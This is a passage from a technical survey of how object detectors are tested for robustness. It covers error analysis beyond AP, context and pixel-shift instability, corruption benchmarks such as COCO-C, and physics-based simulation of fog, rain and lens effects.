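The interaction matters for robustness tests because the AP lost to one type of error can change while the errors themselves stay the same. When Bolya and colleagues raised the IoU threshold for one set of Mask R-CNN boxes from 0.5 to 0.9, AP dropped from 61.7 to 12.0 and the AP lost to background errors dropped from 4.1 to 0.3, although the same boxes still lay on background. Heavy simulated fog can similarly make false alarms look harmless, because the detector finds so little that AP is already low and can hardly fall further. Testers should therefore publish the number of errors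 of each type as well as the AP lost to them.

Real improvements also rarely affect only one type of error. In *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022), a training method that corrected inaccurate boxes greatly reduced localisation errors, as intended, but also reduced missed objects. The rise in AP calculated by removing one type of error and changing nothing else therefore does not predict how much an engineer would gain by working on that type.

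### What one AP figure hides

Armory, a software toolkit for testing models against deliberate attacks, comes with reference results for scenes rendered in CARLA. These results, titled *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, list error rates beside AP, with "disappearance" meaning a miss and "hallucination" meaning a false alarm. The rates for disappearance, misclassification and correct detection add up to about 1, which suggests that each real object falls into exactly one of these groups.

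In one comparison, a detector that uses colour and depth images has a mean AP of 0.87 on 31 clean street images. An attack that places a specially computed patch in the scene lowers this to 0.76, the same AP that a colour-only detector has on clean images.

| Detector and images | Mean AP | Disappearance | Misclassification | Hallucinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth, clean | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
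| Colour and depth, patch attack | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.68 |
| Colour only, clean | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 3.97 |

The two detectors with an AP of 0.76 would cause different problems in a car. The colour-only detector misses almost twice as many objects as the one under attack, so the car could hit something, while the extra false alarms from the detector under attack could make the car brake unnecessarily. The attack works mainly by adding boxes. Hallucinations rose by more than four per image, while the share of missed objects rose by four percentage points. With only 31 images, small differences between these figures mean little, but the increase in false alarms is large.

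### When one object changes the detection of another

Adding an object to one corner of an image can change a detector's output elsewhere, contrary to what a tester might assume. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed this in *The Elephant in the Room* by cutting an elephant out of one photograph and pasting it at different positions in a picture of a living room. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book that the elephant did not touch, and changed the label of a chair to couch.

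To measure the effect, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. At each position, they matched the boxes on the original objects with those from the unaltered image and averaged the overlaps, counting unmatched boxes as zero. The average fell below 0.5 in 20.6% of positions, but in many of these the pasted object partly hid something. Among positions where it covered none of the originally detected objects, the average fell below 0.5 in 4.5% and below 0.99 in 22.4%, so small movements of distant boxes were much more common than large changes. Because the comparison uses the detector's output on the unaltered image rather than ground truth, it measures instability, not accuracy.

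Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. One is a chain reaction in NMS. The pasted object hides part of object A, and A's box disappears. A box on object B that A's box had suppressed then returns and may suppress another in turn. Another cause is that a detector uses pixels far outside the box when it assigns a class. In one image, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box did not correct the label. Also blacking out the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat produced the label "cat", but filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the label to "dog". Detectors without NMS avoid the chain reaction, but they too use information from a wide area. The sharp edges of the pasted objects and the unlikely combinations of objects may have made the effect stronger.

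*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) turned the idea into an automatic test. A metamorphic test checks that two outputs are related as they should be, so it needs no ground truth. Wang and Su's program inserts an object into an image where it overlaps nothing, then checks that the detections of all other objects match those from the original image. Across eight detectors, four of them commercial services, it reported 38,345 failures from 292,206 images, or 13%. The program looks for positions likely to cause errors, so this figure doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. The failures Wang and Su checked by hand were missed objects or detections of objects that weren't there, with no wrong classes or badly placed boxes.

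More realistic edits may interfere less with the detection of other objects in the scene. *MObI* (2025) uses a diffusion model to insert objects into driving recordings. One test replaced 372 real objects with generated versions of the same objects and ran a detector that combines cameras with a laser scanner. The detector's boxes around untouched objects remained almost identical. This test is much milder than adding an elephant to a living room, since each new object resembles the one it replaced and stands in the same place.

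The surroundings can also affect how well a detector finds an object. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors, including YOLO26 and the older Faster R-CNN, on single objects placed on new photographic backgrounds. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, misses rose for all five detectors, by between 90% and 227%, while false alarms fell by between 33% and 61%. YOLO26 kept 93% of its AP on average even though its misses rose by 159%. Such percentages can look large when a detector missed few objects to begin with.

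Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the lost objects. On the backgrounds that least suited the object, the share of objects with any reasonably placed box fell by 22.5%, while the mean confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Pasting artefacts could also explain these results, so Zlotnikov and colleagues examined unaltered COCO photographs. AP was 23% to 35% lower for objects in scenes where their class rarely appears than for those in a middle group. It was also 6% to 14% lower where object and scene were most strongly associated, which is harder to explain. Real photographs differ in many other ways, such as object size, so this comparison supports the finding but does not prove it.

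### Shifts of a single pixel

Detections can change even when the scene stays the same. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each COCO image on a slightly larger black background in four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction. An ideal detector would shift its boxes with the image and change nothing else. They then searched for the combinations of positions that gave the highest and lowest AP over the whole dataset.

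| Detector | AP at IoU 0.50, unshifted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

For RetinaNet on a sample of 100 images, shifts of up to 15 pixels widened the range to between 53.6 and 75.1, partly because the search covered 256 positions per image instead of four. The unshifted score lies near the middle of each range, so the effects of random shifts would largely cancel out over a full test set, although a shift can still affect the detection of a pedestrian in a single frame.

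The main suspected cause is downsampling. To save computation, a network repeatedly reduces the resolution of its internal image, for example by keeping every second value. Moving the input by one pixel changes which values are kept. Blurring before each reduction lessens the effect, and narrowed the range from 6.4 points to 4.6 for Faster R-CNN. Giving CenterNet a full-resolution output made little difference. CenterNet was also the least stable of the three despite having trained on randomly cropped images, which should make a network insensitive to position.

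Newer work on image classifiers suggests that network design can remove most of the instability. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a small transformer gave the same label after a random whole-pixel shift for 83.7% of images. A version redesigned to avoid downsampling errors did so for 99.2%, with the same accuracy. Detectors must also keep their boxes and confidence scores stable, so the result may not fully apply to them.

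If a weather filter also resizes or moves the image slightly, some detections will change for that reason alone. A robustness test should therefore begin with running the detector on shifted clean images, to measure how much the detections change without simulated weather.

### Small, distant and hidden objects

Objects cover fewer pixels as they get farther from the camera. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres and 17 pixels high at 100 metres. Each cell in RetinaNet's finest prediction grid is eight pixels wide and high, so the pedestrian at 100 metres is about two cells tall.

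Small objects are also harder for transformer-based detectors. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) reports that Deformable DETR, a successor to DETR, has an AP of 26 on small COCO objects and 59 on large ones. These groups also contain different kinds of objects, since spoons are usually small and buses large. Zlotnikov and colleagues isolated the effect of size by shrinking an object within its own photograph and filling the gap. Across their five detectors, misses of the shrunken objects rose by 106% on average, ranging from 41% to 168%. Enlarging objects improved AP slightly.

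Small objects also change which errors dominate on a dataset. Bolya and colleagues found that Mask R-CNN's main problem on Cityscapes, which has many distant road users, was missed objects, and that it made almost no background errors. A filter that removes fine detail will therefore probably lower AP more on Cityscapes than on a dataset of close-up photographs, even with the same detector.

Partial occlusion removes visual evidence of an object and adds misleading evidence from whatever stands in front. In some datasets the box surrounds only the visible part of the object, and in others it surrounds the estimated full extent, so a detector trained under one rule and tested under the other will seem to make localisation errors. If a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian, for example, a perfect box around the visible half has an IoU of 0.5 with a full-body box. In a rendered scene,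 the tester can vary the hidden fraction in steps while leaving the pedestrian unchanged, and report misses at each step.

### Errors over time

Driving software receives video, but AP treats each frame separately. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames and the detector misses 20 of them. Recall is 0.8 regardless of which frames it misses. The rest of the system can fill the gaps if the detector misses every fifth frame, but if it misses 20 frames in a row at 20 frames per second, the pedestrian goes undetected for a full second.

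Flicker is the repeated disappearance and return of an object's bounding box. It often occurs when the object's confidence score stays close to the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 in successive frames make the box appear, vanish and reappear. A moving camera adds to flicker because it shifts the object slightly on the pixel grid in every frame, and detectors are sensitive to small shifts.

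A detector can find an object in every frame and still place its box inconsistently. *Imitation Learning-based Direct Visual Servoing using the Large Projection Formulation* (2024) describes a robot arm that uses YOLOv2-tiny, a small and by then old detector, to steer towards an object. The corners and proportions of the boxes often varied considerably between consecutive frames that looked identical. These jumps disturbed the control loop, especially near the target, where only small corrections remained. The developers averaged the corners over the last 50 frames, which was possible because the object did not move quickly. On a road, the same averaging would cause a dangerous delay, because the average for a box moving 2 pixels per frame would lag about 50 pixels behind.

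Identity switches arise in the tracker, which runs after the detector, links detections from successive frames and gives each object a number. When two pedestrians cross and one briefly hides the other, the tracker may swap their numbers. If the detector misses a person for too long, the tracker may assign a new number when the person reappears. These errors do not change AP, because every box can still be correct in every frame. But a planner that estimates speed and direction from the tracks could treat a pedestrian who has just left the road as turning back.

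Testers therefore need measures that follow individual objects, such as the longest run of missed frames, the variation in box error from frame to frame and the number of identity switches. A renderer can output each object's identity and box in every frame. *TIVE* (2022) extends TIDE-style error analysis to video instance segmentation, in which a model must also keep each mask on the same object throughout the video.

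## Tests on photographs altered by image filters

Michaelis and colleagues built the benchmark that most later tests with image filters follow. Its three datasets, COCO-C, Cityscapes-C and PASCAL-C, are altered copies of COCO, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. Like COCO, PASCAL VOC is a collection of everyday photographs.

### The 2019 benchmark

The 15 corruptions belong to four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
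- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Developers may not train on any of the test corruptions. Earlier experiments had shown that a network trained on one type of distortion often does no better on another, and no training set can include every condition in which a camera will be used. The benchmark therefore measures how well a detector performs on corruptions that are new to it. Developers may use four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and oversaturated colour. Some of these resemble the test corruptions (Gaussian blur looks much like defocus), so the test corruptions are not all entirely new to a detector tuned on these four.

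Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The PASCAL figures use AP at an IoU of 0.50, while the other two rows use the ten-threshold average. This difference in metric may explain part of the gap between 60.4% and 50.2%. COCO and Cityscapes share a metric and have nearly the same clean score, so the gap between them comes from the images. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes. Results for masks were similar to those for boxes, with Mask R-CNN keeping 49.1% of its mask AP on COCO and 30.5% on Cityscapes.

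### Stronger backbones and new heads

A detector consists of a backbone, which turns the image into a grid of features, and a head, which turns those features into boxes and classes. On COCO, improving the backbone and improving the head raised AP on clean images equally but had different effects on corrupted images.

| Detector and backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
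| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

With a larger backbone, Faster R-CNN lost the same number of points from a higher starting score, so its rPC rose. With the old backbone and a more elaborate head, it lost more points, and its rPC stayed at about 50%. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the test, had a stronger backbone, a better head and extra training data, so we cannot tell from its result how much each contributed.

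How much a filter changed the pixels poorly predicted how much it hurt detection. Across the corruptions in PASCAL-C, Faster R-CNN kept slightly more of its score under filters that changed pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and brightness filters alter every pixel but leave edges and textures largely in place. Impulse noise alters few pixels but sharply lowers the detector's score. A measure of structural similarity, designed to reflect how people judge image quality, predicted the loss little better, with a correlation of 0.48. If each of the 15 corruption types counts as one data point, neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual test.

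### Training on images repainted in other styles

Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture, and many corruptions destroy texture. Michaelis and colleagues tried to make detectors rely more on shape. They used a style-transfer program to repaint every training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, leaving the objects and their boxes in place. Detectors trained only on the repainted images lost much of their AP on clean images, but training on the originals and the repainted copies together avoided most of that loss.

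| Dataset | Clean score, standard → combined | mPC, standard → combined |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 → 80.4 | 48.6 → 56.2 |
| COCO | 36.3 → 34.6 | 18.2 → 20.4 |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 → 36.3 | 12.2 → 17.2 |

The gain on Cityscapes was 41% of the original mPC. Repainting only the images used to pre-train the backbone also helped, but less. None of the 15 corruptions looks like a painting, so the detector had not simply learned to undo the test filters.

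### The check against real weather

Michaelis and colleagues also tested whether these gains carry over to real weather. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos labelled by weather and time of day, and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. They trained a second detector on daytime images and tested it on night-time ones.

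| Real condition | AP, standard training | Share of clear or daytime AP kept | AP, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 27.6 | 99.3% | 28.0 |
| Snow | 23.6 | 84.9% | 24.2 |
| Night | 21.5 | 71.7% | 22.5 |

Michaelis and colleagues warn that many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. The rainy images also come from different drives than the clear ones, so the 99.3% figure for rain does not measure the effect of rain on a fixed scene. There is no figure for fog because the validation set contained only 13 foggy images.

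Combined training helped in all three real conditions, which supports the claim that robustness to filters is related to robustness to weather. But the gains were much smaller than under the filters, at about 1% in rain, 3% in snow and 5% at night. With 725 images per weather condition and no repeated training runs reported, the gains in rain and snow could be due to chance. The same training helped far more on Foggy Cityscapes, though the fog in that dataset is synthetic.

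To exclude images that showed only wet roads, Becker and colleagues went through BDD100K's rainy images by hand for their 2026 monitor of image degradation. They kept only those with rain streaks, reduced visibility or drops on the windscreen. They also tested the monitor on *Seeing Through Fog*, a dataset recorded in actual bad weather. When a dense-fog image and a clear one were drawn at random, the monitor gave the foggy one the higher degradation score 77% of the time. Adding synthetic weather filters to its training raised this to 82%, and raised the figure for heavy rain from 79% to 87%. Filtered weather therefore shares some visible features with real weather. But without that extra training, the monitor reached 97% on the most severe filtered images, so real weather is harder to recognise.

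### Newer detectors

Filters remain the standard robustness test for new detectors, which still lose accuracy on filtered images. Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on a version of COCO in which each image has one corruption, at five severities. AP fell steadily as severity increased, with similar curves for all four detectors. YOLOv10 and RT-DETR need no non-maximum suppression, so removing that step does not by itself protect a detector from corruption.

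The largest comparison, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, has 6,139 evaluations and includes deliberate attacks as well as corruptions. For detectors, it adds eight filters to the usual 15. Several of the new filters use an estimate of how far away each pixel is. These "3D" filters can, for instance, blur only the background or thicken fog with distance.

Detectors with high clean AP generally had better worst-case scores under corruption, but robustness has improved more slowly than clean AP over the years. The backbone again mattered most. DINO and DDQ-DETR, two recent transformer-based detectors, did relatively well with a large modern backbone and very poorly with ResNet-50, the backbone of the 2019 baseline. Transformer backbones were generally more robust than convolutional ones, but ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, was nearly as robust. The number of parameters had only a moderate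 effect.

Two of the 61 detectors, GLIP and MM Grounding DINO, are open-vocabulary, meaning that the user describes the objects to find in words instead of relying on a fixed list of classes. MM Grounding DINO and Co-DETR, which has a fixed class list, had the best combination of scores on clean and corrupted images in the study. Both still failed almost completely under the 3D filters for fog and two kinds of motion blur, and an open vocabulary does not help if the backbone cannot extract the object from the image.

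Kamann and Rother tested segmentation models on corrupted images in 2020. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes earlier such evaluations as often limited to particular designs, datasets or corruptions. In its larger comparison, transformer backbones again gave better worst-case scores. DeepLabv3, an older convolutional design, performed badly on corrupted images. InternImage did best, but its mIoU still fell substantially. The study also reports that segmentation scores on filtered images correlate strongly with scores in real bad weather.

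### Aerial photographs

Objects in aerial images are small, appear at any angle and are often densely packed, so results from street scenes may not apply. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applied 19 corruptions (the usual 15 plus the four meant for tuning) to the 937 test images of DOTA, a dataset with 15 classes such as planes, ships and storage tanks. The detectors draw rotated boxes, and a match requires an IoU of at least 0.50.

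Ten of the eleven detectors kept between 52% and 55% of their AP, with little difference between those that first propose regions and those that predict boxes directly. The eleventh, ReDet, kept 60%. He and colleagues credit the design of its network, in which rotating an object rotates the features in a predictable way.

For most of the detectors, the type of corruption mattered far more than the choice of detector. They kept 27% to 35% of their clean AP under noise and 62% to 73% under the weather filters. Brightness reduced AP the least and zoom blur the most, to between 14 and 18. The procedure may explain part of the zoom blur result. Zoom blur blends an image with enlarged copies of itself, and He and colleagues applied it before cutting the large images into tiles. At 10% enlargement, a vehicle 1,000 pixels from the centre is smeared over 100 pixels, which can be longer than the vehicle.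 A plane-mounted camera would rarely produce such an image.

Clouds are common in aerial images but are not on the standard list, so He and colleagues made a separate test for them. They took 30 cloudy scenes from Landsat 8 satellite images, subtracted a brightness threshold to remove the ground, rescaled what remained and blended it into the clear DOTA images. Detectors kept 79% to 86% of their AP. They detected objects outside the clouds almost as well as before, so the average is a poor measure of how well they detect objects under clouds.

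They then tested one detector, RoI Transformer, with eight different backbones. Using a deeper ResNet made almost no difference to rPC, which was 52.5% with ResNet-50 and 52.6% with ResNet-152. In the 2019 tests on COCO, by contrast, the deeper network was more robust. ConvNeXt-T, which is about the size of ResNet-50, raised rPC to 63.8%, though clean AP fell slightly. Swin-L, a transformer with seven times as many parameters, reached 61.5%. Together with the results in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, this suggests that the newer backbones are robust more because of their design and training than because they are larger or use transformers.

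Ordinary changes to the training images had much less effect. Rotating them at random raised RoI Transformer's mPC from 39.9 to 41.2 but lowered the mPC of a second detector, Rotated RetinaNet, from 37.3 to 36.5. Combining four images into a mosaic lowered mPC for both detectors.

### Unlike corruptions in one list

On DOTA, RoI Transformer kept about 29% of its AP under noise and 62% under weather, so its average depends heavily on which filters are in the list. If each filter matched its group's average, the same detector would have an rPC of 35% on a list of four noise filters and one weather filter, and 55% on a list of one noise filter and four weather filters.

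In their 2026 taxonomy, Becker and colleagues object to grouping filters by appearance alone. Blur can come from an out-of-focus lens, movement during the exposure or the camera's smoothing software. Defocus depends on distance, and motion blur depends on speed and shutter time, while smoothing is often uniform across the image. A detector that passes a test with one generic blur filter may fail with another, and an engineer who knows only that blur caused the failure does not know whether to change the lens, the shutter time or the software.

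Becker and colleagues label each corruption twice, by its main cause and its main visible effect. The cause arises at one of four stages: the environment, the lens and sensor, the image-processing software, or the transfer of data through the system. The effects include noise, blur, weather, compression and occlusion. Combining the labels gives twelve groups. Some corruptions have mixed causes, and Becker and colleagues treat the choice of group for these as a convention.

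The COCO-Degradation benchmark combines 19 filters in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 that imitate camera faults, such as a damaged sensor, a wrong white balance or a loose data cable. One of the benchmark's measures of filter strength, LPIPS, compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them and is 0 for identical images.

| Filter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
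|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality set | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Saturation, ImageNet-C style | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Faulty gamma correction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

At level 3, one Gaussian blur is more than twice as strong as the other, and the saturation filter is milder than it is at level 1. Four of the image-quality filters, including "colour shift" and "colour block", showed no change at any level on any of the three measures. If these filters really do nothing, including them in an average raises a detector's rPC without testing the detector.

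YOLOv10 lost more AP under the ImageNet-C filters than under the image-quality filters at the same level, as expected from the measured strengths of the two blurs. Some of the camera faults caused abrupt failures instead of a gradual decline. An average over all 59 filters would hide these patterns. Reporting scores by cause, with the measured strength beside each level, avoids this.

The amount a filter changes pixel values does not predict how much AP a detector will lose. At level 5, the brightness filter changes pixel values in COCO images slightly more than Gaussian noise does. Yet on DOTA, RoI Transformer scored 63.5 under the brightness filter and 19.8 under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five levels.

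### Where filters work and where they fail

Filters are best suited to comparing detectors. Every detector receives the same pixels and is scored against the same boxes, and anyone with the code can repeat the test years later. A developer can run the full set after each software update and trace a drop in performance to particular objects in particular images. The scenes are real, so the result does not depend on how well someone modelled a street or a pedestrian. The comparison holds for the filters tested, and it is most useful for faults that arise in the camera, such as sensor noise and compression, because these, like filters, act on a finished or nearly finished image.

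The standard fog filter ignores distance, which matters because weather affects the light before it reaches the camera. The near-total failures under 3D fog in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* may mean that flat filters understate how difficult fog is for detectors, or only that level 3 of the 3D fog is stronger than the flat fog.

Changes in lighting are even harder to imitate with a filter. Darkening a daytime photograph keeps the shadows cast by the sun and leaves the headlights off. A real night scene has glare, reflections on wet asphalt and people who are visible only when a lamp lights them. The standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, so a good score on it doesn't show how a detector would perform on the night images on which Faster R-CNN lost more than a quarter of its AP.

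A filter also cannot change the scene that was photographed. One that draws snowflakes over a summer street does not cover the lane markings, put pedestrians in thick coats or move parked cars further into the road to make room for cleared snow. Corruptions also occur together, as when a car with a dirty camera lens drives through rain at night. Testers can apply several filters in sequence, but the order changes the result, and 15 filters at five levels each already allow 5,250 ordered pairs of different filters.

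## Tests that model the physics of weather, lenses and sensors

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones because light from farther away passes through more droplets. A physical model can reproduce this effect, unlike the standard fog filter, if the tester knows the distance from the camera to the surface in each pixel.

### The fog equation

Most simulated fog follows a standard optical model:

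I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's colour in the clear photograph, and I is its colour in fog. A is the atmospheric light, the colour of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d in metres and on the attenuation coefficient β, which sets how thick the fog is.

At β = 0.02 per metre, the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera, t, is about 37% from 50 metres and 14% from 100 metres. Light scattered by the fog replaces the rest, so contrast shrinks in proportion to t. Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40, the wall just behind it 100 and the fog 200. At 50 metres the coat and wall become 141 and 163, a difference of 22 instead of 60. At 100 metres the difference is 8. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is 2.996/β, or about 150 metres here.

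Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this model to create Foggy Cityscapes. Their main difficulty was distance, because the estimates supplied with Cityscapes, computed from a pair of cameras, contain large holes and severe errors. They discarded values that were inconsistent between the two camera images, divided each photograph into about 2,000 small regions of similar colour, and fitted a flat surface to each region that had enough good values. They gave each remaining region the surface of a nearby region of similar colour. Finally, they smoothed the transmission to align it with the edges in the photograph.

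Some errors in the estimated distances remain. Overestimating a distance by 10 metres lowers the transmission t by 18% at β = 0.02 and by 45% at β = 0.06, whatever the true distance. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports that colour textures leaked into the transmission in Foggy Cityscapes, so a pattern on a flat wall could receive fog of varying thickness. A revised version reduces this by using the boundaries between labelled objects.

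*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to rendered streets, for which the renderer provides exact distances. It also warns that datasets usually store depth, measured straight ahead from the camera, while the effect of fog depends on distance along the line of sight. For a pixel 30 degrees off centre, that distance is 15% longer than the stored depth.

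### Results on Foggy Cityscapes

Michaelis and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on three of the dataset's five fog densities. "Combined training" again means training on the original images plus copies restyled to look like paintings.

| β per metre | Visibility | AP, standard training | Share of clear AP kept | AP, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | – | 36.4 | – | 36.3 |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2 | 83.0% | 32.2 |
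| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1 | 69.0% | 29.9 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7 | 51.4% | 26.2 |

In the thickest fog tested, the detector lost 17.7 points, and combined training recovered 7.5 of them, so the foggy images still contained much of the information that the standard detector failed to use. The test did not include the two denser versions, with visibility of 100 and 50 metres.

Most Cityscapes photographs show clear skies, and simulated fog over sharp shadows doesn't look much like real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected a refined set with overcast skies and a fog colour taken from sky pixels. Only 52 of the 500 validation images qualified. The clean AP of 36.4 matches the figure Michaelis and colleagues report for the whole validation set, so their foggy test probably included the unconvincing images too.

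Sakaridis and colleagues also checked their synthetic fog against 101 photographs of real foggy roads. A segmentation model trained on clear images had an mIoU of 34.9 on these photographs. Further training on 498 synthetic foggy images raised it to 37.8, but only to 36.2 when a cruder method was used to fill in missing distances, so about half of the modest gain came from more accurate distances. These results support using synthetic fog for training, but the evidence for using it in tests is weaker, because scores under simulated fog correlate only weakly with scores on the real foggy images in ACDC.

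The model also assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere and has the same colour across the image. The assumption about colour generally holds only by day, because at night headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly, each producing its own glow.

### Rendering rain

Rain dims the scene, draws streaks across it, wets the road and leaves drops on the glass. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, simulate the first two effects physically. The tester picks a rainfall rate between 5 mm an hour, which is very light rain, and 200 mm, a very heavy storm. The program then works through these steps:

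1. It treats drops too small or distant to fill a pixel as thin fog, with t = exp(−0.312 R^0.67 d), where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d the distance in kilometres.
2. For drops larger than 1 mm, a particle simulator calculates the position of each one when the shutter opens and when it closes. The car's speed affects both positions, which become the two ends of a streak.
3. The program takes the best match from a database of streak images and warps it to fit those ends.
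4. It computes the streak's brightness. A drop collects light from a field of about 165 degrees, much wider than a camera's, so the program has to estimate what lies outside the photograph.
5. It blurs each streak according to its distance, blends it into the image, and restores the original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

Under the formula in the first step, rain falling at 100 mm per hour lets through half of the light from an object 100 metres away, as does fog with a visibility of about 440 metres. Only about 1% of the drops are large enough in the image to become streaks.

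None of these steps makes the road look wet or darkens the sky. To add these effects, Tremblay and colleagues trained an image-translation network, CycleGAN, on separate sets of clear and rainy photographs, then added the physics-based rain to its output. The network produces convincing wet streets, but testers can't set the amount of rain. It also blurs the whole image and sometimes adds false details, such as the reflection of a pole that isn't there. When 67 people rated the realism of the rain from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77, the network alone 0.68, the combination 0.52 and the physics-based rain alone 0.44.

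On KITTI images with rain simulated with a physical model at 200 mm an hour, all six detectors lost at least 12% of their AP, and three of them lost 25% to 30%. Six segmentation models on Cityscapes lost more, almost 60% in strong rain. One of them, ESPNet, was among the best three in clear weather but lost 85% of its score in the heaviest rain and came last. A ranking on clear images can therefore mislead someone choosing a model for a wet climate.

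Tremblay and colleagues compared these results with real rain from nuScenes, a set of driving recordings. They kept only frames whose weather label agreed with a historical weather database. YOLOv2, an older detector, had an AP of 32.53 on clear images and 16.30 on rainy ones according to the main text, but one table lists 24.70 and 11.09. The drop is about 50% using the first pair of figures and 55% using the second.

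Neither simulation matched that loss closely. With physical rain alone, YOLOv2's AP fell from 34.6 to 20.4 at 200 mm an hour, a smaller relative loss than in the real rain. With the translation network added, it fell to 7.5 at only 100 mm an hour. The comparison is rough because the rain rate in the real images is unknown and they come from different drives. But the real images were dark and showed no streaks. They had blurred drops on the lens, which the physical method doesn't simulate.

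Further training on images with physically simulated rain raised YOLOv2's AP in real rain from 16.30 to 19.68. Since those images contained no visible streaks, the detector must have learned something more general than how to ignore them. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 609 rainy images in the real test set come from only 15 scenes.

### Drops on the glass

A drop on the lens or windscreen looks nothing like a falling one, because it is so far out of focus. The diameter of the blur on the sensor is

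c = |d − s| f² / (d (s − f) N),

where d is the distance to the object, s the distance at which the lens is focused, f the focal length and N the f-number, which is lower for a wider opening. Tremblay and colleagues use this formula for their streaks, with a 6 mm lens focused at 6 metres for KITTI. If the f-number is 2 and each pixel is 5 micrometres wide, a car 50 metres away is blurred by half a pixel and a falling drop one metre away by 3 pixels. A drop on glass 5 centimetres from the lens is blurred by about 70. It appears as a soft patch in which light from elsewhere in the scene covers whatever is behind it.

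In the preprint *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, Hsiang and Chen (2023) judged that driving simulators could not yet fully reproduce water drops in front of a windscreen camera. They described three workarounds. Some researchers hold a wet pane of glass in front of a camera, which bends light correctly but works only for static scenes, because each scene needs a second photograph without the water. Others reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and trace light through simulated drops, which takes about three minutes per KITTI image. A third group photographs a computer screen through wet, tilted glass. This method can reuse any labelled dataset, but it may distort colours, and the amount of water is hard to measure.

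### Focus, movement and light

Like weather effects, motion blur depends on distance. When a camera moves during an exposure, nearby objects smear more than distant ones, but an ordinary blur filter smears everything equally. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built 20 corruptions, most of which account for the scene's geometry.

To simulate motion blur, the program turns the photograph into a cloud of coloured points, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps that open behind objects, and combines the resulting views. To simulate focus, it divides the scene into layers by distance, keeps one layer sharp, and blurs the others according to how far they are from it. Adding lights and shadows requires a complete three-dimensional model of the scene, as does occlusion, which the program creates by moving the viewpoint until one object hides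 part of another.

Photographs without measured distances can still be used if a second network estimates the distances. Kar and colleagues tested this by creating corrupted images with both true and estimated distances. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. A similar comparison between their focus blur and that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial program, gave 0.80. Both experiments used a model that predicts the orientation of surfaces, not an object detector. The second also compared two simulations, so it can't show how closely either resembles a photograph.

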